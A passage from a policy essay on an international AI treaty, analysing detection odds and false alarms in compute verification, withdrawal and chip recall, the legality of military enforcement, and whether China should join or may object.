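Shared weaknesses quickly reduce the chance of detection. A government that staffs a secret project with a small, loyal team may defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and its rivals' spies at once. One flaw in a widely used component might defeat all three technical checks. If each set of three always succeeds or fails together, the six checks amount to two, each with a 40% chance of detection, and the combined chance is 1 − 0.6², or 64%.

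A cheating state could hide its site so well that all six checks fail. Suppose this happens in a quarter of cases, and each check still catches 40% of violations overall. Each check must then catch 53% of violations in the remaining cases. Together, the six would catch about 99% of those violations, but only 74% of all violations.

A cheat will also look for the part of the system that inspectors watch least, so Baker and colleagues point out that the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance at the weakest point. If inspectors catch 95% of violations at declared data centres but only 20% at undeclared ones, a sensible cheat builds an undeclared one and faces a 20% chance of being caught. Adding a seventh check at the declared sites would not raise that chance.

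More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the six members wrongly accuses an honest state 5% of the time, at least one will do so in 26% of inspections of honest states. If one state in ten cheats and members act on any single alarm, only about 29% of the states they accuse will be guilty. Waiting for two alarms raises that share to 72%, but lowers the share of cheats they catch from 95% to 77%. A single alarm might justify another inspection, but it would not justify bombing a data centre.

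### Withdrawal

A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, as North Korea claims to have done. Members of an AI treaty could leave in a similar way, and they would keep the chips they had acquired as members unless the treaty prevented that.

Suppose a departing state has 145,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a hundred days. If it starts the run after the 90-day notice period ends, the other members have about six months to respond. If it starts on the day it gives notice, it can finish ten days after its obligations expire. The length of the notice period therefore matters less than whether inspectors stay until it ends.

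Scher and colleagues consider a similar objection. If members destroyed their AI chips and chip factories, a state that broke out of the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the safe uses of AI. Scher and colleagues instead propose keeping the chips and relying heavily on strong verification and the will to enforce the rules.

A treaty could stop a state that withdraws from keeping everything it had gained. In its nuclear cooperation agreements, the United States commonly claims the right to take back material it supplied if the buyer breaks the terms. An AI treaty could include the same right for chips, or it could require chips that stop working unless they receive a new digital permit every few weeks. Permits wouldn't depend on the departing government's cooperation, but they would require hardware that a skilled state couldn't tamper with.

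The arrangements of 2026 avoid this problem because they require very little of governments. A government that loses interest in the San Francisco Declaration can stop sending officials to the working groups.

### Enforcement by force, and the law

States may generally decide whom they trade with, so members could lawfully refuse to sell chips to outsiders, though a country that loses trade may challenge the refusal under trade agreements. But the United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A treaty doesn't bind states that haven't joined it, so its members can't vote themselves a right to attack an outsider's data centre.

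Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is a close precedent. Israel said it had acted in self-defence before Iraq could build a bomb, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, with the United States voting in favour. A state that bombed a data centre because of what its owner might build would probably have an even weaker case, because people disagree much more about what a training run might produce than about what a nuclear weapon does.

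The legal route goes through the Security Council, where the United States and China hold two of the five vetoes. Those two vetoes would be much less of a problem if the countries jointly led a treaty, but Russia could still use its veto to protect itself or a partner such as North Korea.

The legality of covert sabotage, which some strategists recommend as a deterrent, is less clear. Governments disagree about when a cyber operation counts as force, but one that burned down a building would be hard to classify as anything else. Supporters of enforcement may reply that law matters less if humanity's survival is at stake, and a government that believed this might well act anyway. But that argument would justify action only against a project that could plausibly lead to superintelligence, and there is no evidence that Iran or North Korea has one. It wouldn't justify attacking a state for running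 a downloaded model that thousands of other people also use.

### Whether China belongs inside

The best argument for including China is that North Korea can still download the next Chinese model on the day it appears, however tight the allies' chip rules become. Bessent argues that America's lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead helps defenders who can use the stronger American models, but it doesn't stop anyone from getting the Chinese ones.

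The two governments also share some interests. In Shenzhen, Trump named keeping nuclear weapons from Iran as a shared goal, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. According to the Chinese state news agency, Xi said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). These are only statements, but China would suffer too if criminals or terrorists used a Chinese model to attack Chinese hospitals.

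There is also a strong case for keeping China out of any group that studies the most dangerous attacks. Allied agencies accuse Chinese groups of hacking their governments, and the NSA and FBI accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. Remler adds that no Chinese company can refuse the Communist Party's demands.

Zelikow and colleagues propose a plan in which China could stay out of the small defensive coalition but join a separate circle of AI producers. Members of that circle could agree on what not to publish.

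An agreement to restrict publication is easier to verify than limits on training, because anyone can see when a developer publishes a model, without chip counts or inspectors. Such an agreement wouldn't reveal a secret transfer of a model to a friendly government. But that requires a deliberate decision to arm a particular state, whereas publication arms every state without anyone deciding to.

China would want something in return, most likely better access to chips. Its commerce ministry has already threatened countermeasures over the November rule, and its trade truce with the United States expires on 10 January 2027. Selling China more chips would help its companies train stronger models, which the controls are meant to slow. Whether the exchange made sense would depend on whether the United States was more afraid of a stronger China or of more capable isolated states. American officials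 tend to talk about the two as one threat, so they haven't had to choose between them.

### Objections from states outside

China's foreign ministry objected to the San Francisco Declaration the day after the signing. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The declaration doesn't name China but refers to "hostile actors" who might gain a military advantage from stolen or smuggled technology. The State Department has said Pax Silica isn't meant to isolate any country.

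The ideological part of the complaint is weak. The ten signatories don't share a political system, since Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies, and one signatory, India, has long refused to join American alliances. The complaint about exclusion is better founded, because the American rule published on the same day as the declaration explicitly restricts Chinese companies, even if the declaration does not.

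Poorer and nonaligned countries could object that they had no part in writing the rules. Bitter makes a similar point about the G7, whose arrangements exclude China and so have an uncertain claim to represent the world. Defenders of small groups can reply that they act faster, which matters when a dangerous model may be downloadable within months. This argument is persuasive for sharing warnings, which does outsiders no harm, but much less so for chip controls, which can deny a country computing power it wants for hospitals and schools.

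The objection to the draft treaty would be even stronger, because two powers with vetoes would decide what chips everyone else could own. Scher and colleagues answer that the council reflects where power already lies and that it could admit more members. A better answer is that the United States and China, unlike the nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would have to accept the same limits on new training runs as everyone else. They would, however, keep the best existing models and most of the world's chips.
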